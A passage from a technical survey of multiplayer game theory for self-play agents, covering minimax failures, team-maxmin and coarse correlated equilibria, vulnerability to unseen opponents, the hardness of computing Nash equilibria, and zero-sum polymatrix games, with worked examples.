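|---|---|
| **A** | −½ |
| **B and C, randomising independently** | 0 |
| **B and C, sharing a coin** | −½ |

With separate coins, B and C would disagree half the time, and A would gain ½ each time they did. The proof of the minimax theorem assumes that each side can mix any of its plans in any proportions. But if B and C randomise separately, they cannot play an even mixture of just "both choose 0" and "both choose 1". With a shared coin they can, and the game becomes a two-player zero-sum game between A and a single opponent who controls two votes. The minimax theorem then holds again, and the game's value to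 A is −½.

An agent that finishes its training and then plays a fixed strategy is in the position of the player who commits first. It will not necessarily lose half a point a game, since strangers who know nothing about the agent may well fail to match each other. But the agent has no guarantee that they will fail, and two opponents who always choose 1 out of habit do as much damage as two who agreed to do so.

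A player who sees the opponents' strategies first cannot always secure a payoff of 0, even if those opponents are independent. Ge and colleagues reverse the signs of the payoffs to make a minority game, in which the odd one out gets 1 and the other two lose ½ each. If B always chooses 0 and C always chooses 1, A is in the majority whatever A does and loses ½. This is also a clear case of the poker problem, because any choice by A completes an equilibrium and gives A the same payoff, but A's choice decides whether B or C gets 1. Ge and colleagues therefore ask under what conditions an agent can still secure an equal share of the total payoff.

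### When the opponents form a team

In the worst case, an agent's unseen opponents all work against it. The standard model of this is a team game, in which several players with the same payoff face one adversary. In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) studied teams that can agree on their strategies beforehand but must randomise separately. The team chooses the strategies that give it the highest guaranteed payoff, whatever the adversary does.

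They proved that this choice always forms part of a Nash equilibrium, known as a team-maxmin equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the result to infinite games and gives a short argument for the second part. In any equilibrium, the adversary's strategy is a best response, so the team receives the worst payoff its strategies can yield. The team-maxmin strategies have the highest worst-case payoff, so no other equilibrium can give the team more.

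Farina's lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (2021) analyze a version of matching pennies in which a team of two plays against an adversary. Each of the three players secretly shows heads or tails, and the team wins 1 from the adversary if all three pennies match. Otherwise nobody wins anything. If the teammates show heads with probabilities x and y, the adversary can hold them to the smaller of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y), which is largest when both toss fair coins. The team then wins ¼ on average. If the adversary has to commit first, its best strategy is also to toss a fair coin, but the teammates can then both show heads and win ½ on average.

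The adversary's position is much like the agent's. When all three players toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and the adversary loses ¼ a game on average. Neither teammate can gain by changing alone, because the other's coin still matches the adversary's only half the time. If both switch to heads, the adversary's average loss doubles to ½. In another equilibrium, the teammates both show heads and the adversary shows tails and loses nothing. An adversary who learned this equilibrium and then met a pair showing tails would lose 1 every game.

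The team-maxmin equilibrium therefore guarantees the team a payoff but gives the lone player no such protection. It is useful to an agent mainly as a benchmark, since the gap between ¼ and ½ measures how much the adversary loses when its opponents stop acting independently. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals note that approximate equilibria of these team games can be computed efficiently, though it is thought that exact ones cannot. Better algorithms would not remove the adversary's loss in matching pennies, which remains even when everyone knows the exact equilibrium.

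Teammates may need very little to coordinate. Farina's notes distinguish teammates who never communicate from those who agree on a random plan before the game and those who can talk privately throughout. The minimax theorem fails in the first case and holds in the other two. Teammates who have already settled on a method don't need to talk just before the game to share a random plan, because each can draw it from a common signal, such as a clock. In matching pennies, this is enough for the team to win ½ whichever side commits first.

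Unseen opponents are usually not a team, though. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players in Adversarial Team Games* (2025) observes that earlier work on team games assumed that all teammates have the same payoff. In the majority vote game, B and C have partly opposed interests, since each would be willing to leave the other in the minority. A team calculation therefore gives the agent's worst case, which may be much worse than its likely result.

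### The Lemonade Stand Game

In the Lemonade Stand Game, players can do badly just by choosing their equilibria separately, whereas the earlier examples needed opponents who happened to agree with one another. In the version that Brown and Sandholm describe, three or more players each pick a point on a ring at the same time, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player works out one of these equilibria alone, they are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

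*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes the original game. Each of three sellers sets up a stand at one of twelve spots around an island, numbered like the hours on a clock. If all three choose different spots, each earns the sum of the distances to the next stand in either direction. If two share a spot, they earn 6 each and the third earns 12. If all three share a spot, each earns 8. The payoffs always add up to 24.

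Stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock earn 8 each, and no seller can gain by moving alone. The same is true of stands at 1, 5 and 9, or at 3, 7 and 11. If each seller has learned a different one of these equilibria, A might set up at 12, B at 1 and C at 11. A is then one spot from each rival and earns 2, the lowest payoff in the game, while B and C earn 11 each. All three chose a spot from an equilibrium, but A could have earned 10 by moving to 6 o'clock, for example.

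Sellers can protect themselves to some extent by choosing a spot at random. If all three do so, they are in equilibrium and earn 8 each on average. Choosing at random guarantees a seller 6 on average. The worst the other two can do is stand directly opposite each other, and then the third seller earns 6 at any spot. As in the majority vote game, the most cautious Nash strategy guarantees less than its equilibrium payoff, in this case a quarter less.

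Zinkevich and colleagues ran competitions in 2009 and 2010 in which independently written programs played the game for 100 rounds. Nine teams entered each year. The programs usually avoided the worst outcomes, in which someone earns less than 6. These would occur in about 42% of rounds if all three players chose at random, but they occurred in only 14.8% of rounds in the first competition and 1.6% in the second.

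They did so by pairing up. Two stands were directly opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in 2009 and 96.7% in 2010, against 22.9% for random play. In trials before the competition, a program that never moved its stand had beaten a variety of sophisticated programs, probably because a stationary stand is easy to pair with. So strangers can reach an equilibrium if they play long enough to learn each other's habits. But this equilibrium was bad for the third seller, who earns 6 when the other two are opposite each other, whether or not it uses a Nash strategy.

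## What does self-play learn in a multiplayer game, and how is its weakness against strangers measured?

In every example so far, the agent played its part of a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, self-play may not produce one. If every copy of the agent learns by a no-regret rule, their joint play approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which one player's choices can depend on another's. After training, the agent no longer plays with those copies, so its choices lose their connection to the other players' choices.

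### Why no-regret learners can miss a Nash equilibrium

The convergence proof for two-player zero-sum games relies on a fixed strategy getting the same average payoff against an opponent's round-by-round strategies as against the average of those strategies. This is no longer true with two opponents, because the payoff in each round depends on what they do together in that round.

In the majority vote game, a lone dissenter loses 1 and the other two players gain ½ each. Suppose that during training B and C both chose 0 in half of the rounds and both chose 1 in the other half, while A tossed a fair coin. Each player's average strategy is then a fair coin, and A would get 0 on average against two independent fair coins. But in training A got −½ on average, and would have got the same by always choosing 0 or always choosing 1. B and C got ¼ each on average, and either would have got 0 by always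 choosing the same number. So all three players meet the no-regret condition, but their joint play is not a Nash equilibrium.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Game theorists call such a pattern a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). It is a probability distribution μ over complete combinations of actions, one action for each player. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination from μ and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is an ε-CCE if, for every player i and every action a,

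[i's payoff from always playing a while the others follow μ] − [i's payoff when everyone follows μ] ≤ ε.

The player must commit to an action a before hearing the mediator's advice. When ε = 0, no player can gain by doing this, so μ is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

The training record of a group of learners defines such a distribution, in which one of the T rounds is picked at random and every player draws an action from the strategy they used in that round. The left side of the inequality is player i's average regret for a. If no player's average regret exceeds ε, the record is an ε-CCE. With standard no-regret rules, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

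A Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the players randomise separately, so many CCEs are not Nash equilibria. In two-player zero-sum games the distinction hardly matters, because any correlation would favour one player and the other would do better to ignore it. Some learning rules approach stricter equilibria, in which no player wants to deviate even after hearing the advice. MacQueen and Wright work with CCEs because these stricter equilibria are CCEs too, so a guarantee for CCEs covers a wide range of algorithms.

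Self-play has no mediator, such as a traffic light, to coordinate the players, but they share a history. Each player's strategy in round 500 responds to the same 499 earlier rounds, so the strategies tend to be correlated.

In a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, two players each pick a number from 1 to 3. The first player gets 1 if the numbers match, and the second gets 1 if its number is one higher than the first player's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. All other payoffs are 0. Players who always switch to their best response cycle through the six combinations in which somebody wins and never reach the other three. Each gets ½ on average, compared with ⅓ in the Nash equilibrium, where both choose evenly at random.

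*Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues, 2025) alters this game by adding a bonus of up to ½ to both players' payoffs in one of the combinations that the cycle leaves out. The cycle is still a CCE, but choosing evenly at random is no longer a Nash equilibrium. After 16,384 rounds, CFR+, a popular variant of CFR, came within 0.01 of a Nash equilibrium in only 9% of such games, while ordinary CFR did so in 78%.

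### The marginal strategy

After training, the agent has to play without its old partners. Its marginal strategy gives each action the same overall probability as in the CCE, whatever the other players did at the time:

sᵢ(a) = sum of μ(a, b) over all combinations b of the other players' actions.

An agent can play this strategy by picking one of the T past rounds at random before each game and using its strategy from that round. The players would reproduce the CCE if they all used the same random round, but the correlation disappears if each picks a round separately.

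MacQueen and Wright give a two-player example in which this ruins the result. Each cell of the table shows the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column a | Column b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row a** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Row b** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose μ puts probability ½ on both playing a and ½ on both playing b. Each player then gets 0.5 on average. If the row player always played a while the column player followed μ, the row player would get 1 half the time and −1 half the time, which averages 0. Always playing b would average −0.5. Neither improves on 0.5, and the same holds for the column player with the actions exchanged, so μ is a CCE.

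Each player's marginal strategy is an even mix of a and b. If both play their marginals independently, all four cells are equally likely and each player gets (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.25. This is not an equilibrium, because the row player could get 0 by always playing a. Both strategies came from the same training run, and only the correlation between the players' actions was lost. Adding a dummy player makes this a three-player zero-sum game, so the problem can also arise in such games.

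Losing the correlation can also help a player. In the majority vote example, when all three play their marginals, B and C no longer always agree, and A's average payoff rises from −½ to 0.

### Vulnerability

MacQueen and Wright measure an agent's weakness against new opponents by its vulnerability. Let s be a strategy profile, usually the profile of marginal strategies, and let S′ be a set of strategy profiles that the other players might use instead. Player i's vulnerability is

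Vulᵢ(s, S′) = uᵢ(s) − min over s′ in S′ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s′).

The agent keeps its strategy sᵢ, while all the other players may change theirs at once. In the majority vote game, an agent from the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 0 has a vulnerability of 1, because its payoff falls from 0 to −1 if both opponents switch to 1. An agent that tosses a fair coin has a vulnerability of ½.

Vulnerability is measured from the payoff of the marginal profile, which may differ from what the agent earned in training. In the two-by-two example, the row player's even mix earns −0.25 against the column player's even mix and −0.5 against an opponent who always plays b. Its vulnerability is therefore only 0.25, although its payoff has fallen a full point from the 0.5 it earned in training. The most an agent's payoff can fall after training is the loss from decorrelation plus the vulnerability.

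MacQueen and Wright assume that the new opponents randomise independently. This assumption matters only when S′ leaves out some possible strategies. Otherwise, some combination of pure strategies is always among the worst a fixed agent can face, and pure strategies involve no randomising. In card games the worst case is also hard to calculate, because the opponents cannot see each other's cards.

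### Why a small deviation gain does not mean a safe agent

Papers on multiplayer games usually report some form of deviation gain. In a two-player zero-sum game, this also measures safety, because the agent's vulnerability equals the opponent's deviation gain. With more players, the two quantities can differ.

| Game and profile | Largest deviation gain | Vulnerability of one player |
|---|---|---|
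| **Majority vote, everyone chooses 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **Majority vote, three fair coins** | 0 | ½ |
| **Lemonade Stand, stands at 12, 4 and 8** | 0 | 6 |
| **Lemonade Stand, three random spots** | 0 | 2 |

All four profiles are exact Nash equilibria, so every version of deviation gain is 0. This means that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but it doesn't limit how much a player can lose when all the others change. In the third row, a seller who earns 8 in equilibrium earns only 2 if the rivals move in on either side.

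"Exploitability" was originally a measure of safety in two-player zero-sum games, but several authors now use the word for deviation gain in multiplayer games, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses it for the largest gain available to any player and explains the older meaning in a footnote. Fan and Farina use it for the average gain. *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2020) calls the sum of the gains NashD, while many other papers call it NashConv.

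The last column of the next table gives each figure for the marginal profile of the two-by-two example with a dummy player added. The row and column players could each gain 0.25, and the dummy could gain nothing.

| Source | Name | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sychrovský and colleagues** | NashGap | largest gain | 0.25 |
| **Ganzfried** | exploitability | largest gain | 0.25 |
| **Fan and Farina** | exploitability | average gain | 0.17 |
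| **Wang and colleagues** | NashD | sum of gains | 0.5 |

If n players could gain an average of ε by changing strategy alone, one of them could still gain up to nε. These measures are all zero exactly at the Nash equilibria, and none of them shows how much several new opponents could hurt the agent.

### Who counts as an unseen opponent?

An agent's vulnerability also depends on the set S′, for which MacQueen and Wright consider two choices. If S′ contains every possible strategy, it covers opponents who are hostile, careless or specially trained to beat the agent. The resulting bound suits safety-critical uses, but it may be too pessimistic, because the worst opponents may have to hurt themselves to hurt the agent. In the earlier three-player poker hand, B's bad call lost B more than it lost A, so a self-trained B would have learned to fold.

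The narrower set contains only strategies that other self-play runs would produce. For each opponent, it includes the marginal strategy from every equilibrium that the opponent's learning algorithm could reach, and it allows every combination of these strategies across opponents. Two opponents may therefore come from different runs, or even from different algorithms. The set leaves out strategies that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do, because no-regret learners almost stop using them.

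Vulnerability to the narrower set can equal vulnerability to the wider set but never exceed it. In the majority vote game, an agent whose training run settled on 0 gets the worst possible result against two opponents whose runs settled on 1.

Human players make mistakes that self-play would have removed, but they rarely set out to ruin one player no matter how much they lose themselves. Results against a few particular opponents are therefore useful evidence, but they don't bound an agent's losses against others. Fan and Farina tested their agent on Dou Dizhu, a card game in which one player, the Landlord, faces two Peasants who work together. Over 100,000 deals, the agent beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by an average of 0.152 per deal. In each game, one program played the Landlord and the other played both Peasants, so the agent never had to cooperate with a stranger.

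All of this assumes that the agent stops learning after training. If it continues to learn, vulnerability describes only how badly it may do at the start.

### Why nobody can simply compute a Nash equilibrium

Computing a Nash equilibrium directly might avoid the trouble with correlation, but doing so is PPAD-hard for general games, even with only two players. Fast methods exist for two-player zero-sum games.

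PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is a huge network of one-way links in which every point has at most one link in and one link out. Given a point where a line starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. One must exist because the network is finite and the line cannot return to its start or join another line, so it eventually ends. The obvious method is to follow the line, but this can take an astronomical number of steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Nobody has found a fast method for a PPAD-hard problem or proved that none exists.

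Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which is a reason not to expect self-play to find one in general. No-regret rules approach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) quickly. If the players' average strategies always approached a Nash equilibrium as quickly, self-play would be a fast way to solve this hard problem.

In some games with three or more players, every equilibrium has irrational probabilities, which no program can write out exactly. Nash's paper contains a three-player poker game whose only equilibrium involves the square root of 321.

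Equilibria are also hard to compute in some games that are not artificial. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides a number of soldiers among several battlefields. An equilibrium is easy to compute for two players who value the battlefields equally. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) proves that computing one is PPAD-hard with many players who value the battlefields differently, even if each has only three soldiers. Polymatrix games, whose payoffs are sums of payoffs from two-player games, are also hard unless they are constant-sum. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) cites a proof that finding a good approximate equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard even if every player has two actions and interacts with at most three others.

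### How much can a fast algorithm guarantee?

Computer scientists have therefore looked for fast algorithms that guarantee an approximate equilibrium. They rescale all payoffs to between 0 and 1, so a guarantee that no player can gain more than 1 by switching strategies is worthless. The best guarantee is about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three.

Suppose an algorithm for r players guarantees that nobody can gain more than α. A simple method extends this kind of guarantee to r + 1 players.

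1. Fix any action s for the new player and run the algorithm for the other r players.
2. Find the new player's best response b to the result.
3. Let the new player choose s with probability θ = 1/(2 − α) and b otherwise.

The original players can gain at most α when the new player chooses s and at most 1 when it chooses b, so their average gain is at most θα + (1 − θ), which equals θ. The new player can also gain at most θ, because it already chooses its best response with probability 1 − θ. The guarantee therefore goes from ½ for two players to ⅔ for three, ¾ for four, and 1 − 1/m for m players.

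*Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) improved this to about 1 − 1.587/m when m is large enough. If 100 players are enough for the theorem to apply, the guarantee falls from 0.99 to about 0.984, which is still nearly worthless. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that no fixed guarantee below 1 is possible for every number of players if PPAD-ETH is true, the hypothesis that the line-following problem takes almost exponential time. In 2026 preprints, OpenAI and Anthropic's model Claude reported refutations of a similar hypothesis about 3-SAT, but Deng and colleagues point out that PPAD-ETH already allows for speedups of that size.

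### What recent solvers achieve

These guarantees cover the worst possible game, and solvers do much better on particular games. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) found an exact equilibrium of three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature game with four cards, by writing the equilibrium conditions as quadratic constraints. An improved version took 1.1 seconds. With a fifth card, each player has only 20 information states, but the solver did not finish in eight hours.

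Ganzfried's 2026 paper uses an approximate method, FP-PED, to handle larger games. FP-PED first runs fictitious play for 1,000 rounds and keeps the best profile found. It then computes every player's best response, shifts all the strategies slightly in the direction that reduces the players' total gain from deviating, and repeats these two steps. On versions of Kuhn poker with more than four cards, this left no player able to gain as much as a ten-thousandth of a chip by deviating. CFR did very well for several hundred rounds of the five-card game and then became much worse. FP-PED has no worst-case guarantee, and it needs too much memory to run on three-player Leduc poker, a larger game.

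Even an exact solution of three-player, four-card Kuhn poker would not protect the agent, because player B can increase player A's loss while all three players remain in equilibrium.

The way FP-PED shifts strategies builds on a method by Wang and colleagues, which beat both fictitious play and regret matching on a standard collection of games. Their convergence proof assumes that the payoff functions are convex, which is not true of games in general. Without that assumption, a method of this type can stop at a strategy profile that small changes cannot improve but in which players could still gain by switching strategies.

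Sychrovský and colleagues kept the no-regret approach and tried to remove the correlation. Their algorithm, NPCFR+, is a form of CFR in which a neural network predicts the next regrets. They trained the network to keep the record of play close to what the players' separate average strategies would produce. The learner still approaches a CCE whatever the network predicts. They also proved that the less correlation remains in the record, the closer the average strategies are to a Nash equilibrium.

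In three-player Leduc poker, where each player has about 10⁴⁷² pure strategies, the most any player could gain by deviating was 0.001 with NPCFR+ and 0.004 with CFR+, the best of the standard algorithms. But the theorem does not guarantee that the correlation will disappear, and the training does not carry over to other games. Algorithms trained on the altered Shapley games with a positive bonus no longer converged to a Nash equilibrium when the bonus was negative.

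## Which multiplayer games keep part of the minimax theorem?

With three or more players, a player's payoff may depend on what two opponents do together, which is why no-regret self-play can miss a Nash equilibrium. Self-play does approach one, as in two-player zero-sum games, if each player's payoff is a sum of separate payoffs against each opponent and all players' payoffs add up to a constant. The strategies it finds may still be unsafe against unseen opponents.

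### Games made of pairs

A polymatrix game is a network in which every two linked players play a two-player game, called their pairwise game. Each player chooses one strategy for all of its pairwise games, and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs in them.

Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games*, use an example with three players in a row:

a —— b —— c

Players b and c each show heads (H) or tails (T), while a can only show heads. Player a wins 1 from b if their coins match and loses 1 to b otherwise. Likewise, b wins 1 from c if their coins match and loses 1 to c otherwise. Player b must show the same side to both a and c, though it would sometimes prefer to show them different sides.

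| b shows | c shows | a's payoff | b's payoff from a | b's payoff from c | b's total | c's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | **H** | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **H** | **T** | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| **T** | **H** | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **T** | **T** | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In every row, the payoffs of a, b and c add up to 0. A polymatrix game whose payoffs always add up to the same number is a constant-sum polymatrix (CSP) game. If that number is 0, it is also a zero-sum polymatrix game.

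In a polymatrix game, the effect of B's choice on A's payoff cannot depend on what C does. Many multiplayer games don't meet this condition, including the majority vote game. If A and C both choose 0, B's switch from 0 to 1 raises A's payoff from 0 to ½. If C chooses 1 instead, the same switch lowers A's payoff from ½ to −1.

A polymatrix game can also have a constant total payoff even though its pairwise games do not. Cai and colleagues describe a security game in which each evader picks an exit and each inspector checks one exit in their own area. An inspector wins 1 for every evader they catch, and an evader who gets away wins 1, so the payoffs always add up to the number of evaders. But in the pairwise game between an evader and an inspector, the payoffs add up to 1 only if the evader chose an exit in that inspector's area. Otherwise, both get 0.

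*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) gives another example, a fashion game. Conformists want to wear what their neighbours wear, and rebels want to wear something else. If every link joins a conformist to a rebel, exactly one of the two gets what they want on each link, so the total payoff is constant.

### Where the idea came from

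Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games*, trace polymatrix games back to a 1968 paper by Janovskaja. Bregman and Fokin studied zero-sum polymatrix games in papers from 1987 and 1998. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem*, reduced a network of pairwise zero-sum games to one game between two players, each representing everyone in the network. The two also play a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, which forces them to represent each network player equally often.

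Cai and Daskalakis (*On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, 2011) extended the result to networks in which only the players' total payoff has to be zero. They argue that this is essentially the broadest class of multiplayer constant-sum games we can hope to solve with fast methods, because finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in three-player zero-sum games. Cai and colleagues (2016) replaced the earlier constructions with a single linear program, described next.

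### The linear program

A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Computers can solve large ones quickly. For a zero-sum polymatrix game with n players, the variables are a profile y of mixed strategies and one extra number wᵢ for each player i. The program is

minimise w₁ + … + wₙ, subject to wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(s, y₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action s,

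where uᵢ(s, y₋ᵢ) is what i earns by always playing s while the others follow y. Cai and colleagues proved that the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

1. The constraints make wᵢ at least as large as i's best payoff against the others, which is at least as large as i's payoff in y. The payoffs in y add up to 0, so the w's cannot add up to less than 0.
2. The game has a Nash equilibrium, by Nash's theorem. If y is an equilibrium and each wᵢ is i's payoff in it, every constraint holds and the w's add up to 0. The minimum is therefore 0, and every equilibrium is a solution.
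3. In any solution, the w's add up to 0, so none of the inequalities in step 1 can be strict. Every player's payoff in y then equals its best payoff against the others, so y is a Nash equilibrium.

For any y, the smallest possible total of the w's is the sum of the players' deviation gains. Solving the program therefore means finding a profile where that sum is 0.

The proof needs both conditions on the game. Because payoffs come from pairs of players, uᵢ(s, y₋ᵢ) is a weighted sum of the other players' probabilities. In a general three-player game, it would contain products, such as the probability that B plays 0 times the probability that C plays 0, so the constraints would not be linear. Step 1 has a fixed lower limit because the payoffs sum to zero.

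Cai and colleagues also give a proof that does not use Nash's theorem. Every linear program has a dual program with the same optimal value, and applying the argument of step 1 to the dual shows that this value cannot be more than 0. So linear programming alone is enough to prove that these games have an equilibrium, as it is for two players.

The three-player example is small enough to solve by hand. Let β be the probability that b shows heads and κ the probability that c does. The constraints are

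- w_a ≥ 2β − 1,
- w_b ≥ 2κ − 2 and w_b ≥ 2 − 2κ,
- w_c ≥ 1 − 2β and w_c ≥ 2β − 1.

The smallest possible w_b is 2 − 2κ, which is 0 only if κ = 1. The smallest possible w_a + w_c is 0 if β is at most ½, and positive otherwise. So in every equilibrium, c always shows heads and b shows heads at most half the time.

### Why self-play finds an equilibrium

The linear program also shows that correlation does not matter in these games. Let μ be a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), s the profile of its marginal strategies, and wᵢ player i's average payoff under μ.

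1. Suppose player i always plays an action a while the others follow μ. Its payoff is a sum of payoffs against single opponents, and each opponent plays its own actions with the same probabilities under μ as under s. Player i therefore earns uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ), exactly as if the others had randomised separately.
2. Because μ is a CCE, player i cannot gain by committing to a, so wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) for every action a. The profile s and the numbers wᵢ therefore satisfy the constraints of the linear program.
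3. The payoffs add up to 0 for every combination that μ can produce, so the w's add up to 0. This is the minimum, so s is a Nash equilibrium.

If μ is only an ε-CCE, the inequality in step 2 holds after adding ε to each wᵢ. The w's then add up to nε, so the players' deviation gains at s add up to at most nε. The marginal strategies of an ε-CCE therefore form an nε-Nash equilibrium of a CSP game, as MacQueen and Wright state. With five players and ε = 0.01, no player can gain more than 0.05 by deviating.

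The agent also loses almost nothing when it stops playing with its training partners. With an exact CCE, each player earns the same from the marginal strategies as it did in training. With an ε-CCE, a player loses at most (n − 1)ε, because no player gains more than ε from switching to the marginal strategies and the payoffs still add up to 0. But in the two-by-two example with a dummy player, the row player's payoff fell from 0.5 to −0.25. That game is zero-sum but not polymatrix, since the dummy's payoff depends on what the other two do together.

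Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, proved that in self-play on a zero-sum polymatrix game, the sum of the deviation gains at the players' average strategies equals the sum of their average regrets. If three players finish with average regrets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, their deviation gains add up to 0.06. With any no-regret rule, that sum goes to zero.

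They also found a way to make the strategies in use converge, not only the averages. Each player's learning rule recommends a strategy in every round, but the player uses the average of all recommendations so far. Because payoffs add up across opponents, a player can compare its results from two successive rounds to work out how each action would have done against the opponents' newest recommended strategies. The learning rule needs only that information, so it keeps its guarantee, and the strategies in use approach an equilibrium.

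If the players can see what every action would have earned, the remaining gain from deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so halving it takes about twice as many rounds. If they see only their own payoffs, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/5), and halving it takes about 32 times as many. The guarantee holds only if every player uses the method, and it does not cover neural networks.

### What does not carry over

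Cai and colleagues showed that three properties of two-player zero-sum games can fail in zero-sum polymatrix games. A player's payoff may differ from one equilibrium to another, an equilibrium strategy need not be a maxmin strategy, and equilibria need not be interchangeable.

The game with three players in a row shows the first two failures. Write a profile as (a's strategy, b's strategy, c's strategy).

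| Equilibrium | a's payoff | b's payoff | c's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(H, T, H)** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **(H, even mix of H and T, H)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both are equilibria because no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Player a has no choice. As long as c shows heads, b earns 0 whichever side it shows, because it wins 1 from one neighbour and loses 1 to the other. Player c wants to differ from b, so heads is a best response as long as b shows heads at most half the time. Player c earns 1 in one equilibrium and 0 in the other, so the game has no single value for c.

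Player c's maxmin strategy is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees 0 against any b. No equilibrium contains this strategy, because if c tosses a coin, b's best response is to show tails and beat a, and then c would do better to show heads. In this game, c therefore learns through self-play to always show heads, which guarantees only −1.

b can inflict that loss without lowering its own payoff. If b switches from tails to heads in the equilibrium (H, T, H), its payoff stays at 0, c's drops from 1 to −1, and a's rises from −1 to 1. In an equilibrium of a game between b and c alone, b could not hurt c like this. Here, b's move affects its results against both a and c, and the two effects cancel.

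A stranger that had also trained by self-play would do less harm. It would show heads at most half the time, so c would still earn at least 0.

In the second game, three-way matching pennies, equilibria are not interchangeable. Each player plays matching pennies against both of the others and shows them both the same side. Player a wants to match b, b wants to match c, and c wants to match a.

| Profile | a's payoff | b's payoff | c's payoff | Equilibrium? |
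|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(H, H, H)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| **(T, T, T)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| **(T, H, H)** | 0 | 2 | −2 | no |

When all three coins match, each player wins one pairwise game and loses the other, and would do the same after switching. But if a follows the equilibrium (T, T, T) while b and c follow (H, H, H), c loses both its games and would earn 2 by switching to tails. This happens even though all three players are using Nash strategies and two of them are following the same equilibrium.

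The equilibria of this game are exactly the profiles in which all three players show heads with the same probability. Averaging two equilibria always gives another, a property that survives because the equilibria are the solutions of a linear program. For example, averaging (H, H, H) and (T, T, T) gives the equilibrium in which each player shows heads with probability ½. In the majority vote game, by contrast, the profile in which each player chooses 0 with probability ¾ is not an equilibrium, although it lies between two that are.

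### Making every pairwise game constant-sum

In both of these games, every pairwise game is itself zero-sum, so uneven totals within the pairs don't cause the failures. Allowing uneven totals doesn't make the class of CSP games more general either. Cai and colleagues showed how to rewrite any CSP game so that every pairwise game has a constant total, without changing any player's payoff for any combination of actions.

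Take two linked players, i and j, and let S(r, s) be the sum of their payoffs in their pairwise game when i plays r and j plays s. Pick one action of each player as its reference action and write it as 1. If everyone else's actions stay fixed, all payoffs outside this pairwise game depend on r alone, on s alone, or on neither. Since the total over the whole game is constant, S(r, s) must also split into a part that depends on r and a part that depends on s. This means that

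S(r, s) = S(r, 1) + S(1, s) − S(1, 1).

The transformation subtracts S(r, 1) − S(1, 1) from i's payoff in this pairwise game, and S(1, s) − S(1, 1) from j's.

1. The two new payoffs add up to S(r, s) − S(r, 1) − S(1, s) + 2S(1, 1). By the equation above, this equals S(1, 1), which is the same for all r and s.
2. What i loses or gains in this way depends only on its own action. Added up over all of i's pairwise games, it is the amount by which the total payoff of all players would change if i switched from action 1 to r while everybody else played their reference actions. In a constant-sum game that amount is 0, so i's overall payoff stays the same.

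A small version of the security game has one evader and two inspectors. Inspector X covers exits 1 and 2, and inspector Y covers exits 3 and 4. The reference action is exit 1 for both the evader and X, and exit 3 for Y. Each cell gives the evader's payoff, then the inspector's.

| What happens | With X, before | With Y, before | With X, after | With Y, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evader uses exit 1, X checks it** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
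| **Evader uses exit 1, X checks exit 2** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Evader uses exit 3, Y checks it** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Evader uses exit 3, Y checks exit 4** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

After the change, the payoffs in the game with X always add up to 1 and those in the game with Y to 0. The evader's overall payoff is still 0 if caught and 1 otherwise. The equilibria and guaranteed payoffs of the whole game are the same as before, because they depend only on overall payoffs. But the pairwise games have changed, so an evader who cared only about the game with X would now be willing to use exit 3, which used to give a payoff of 0 there.

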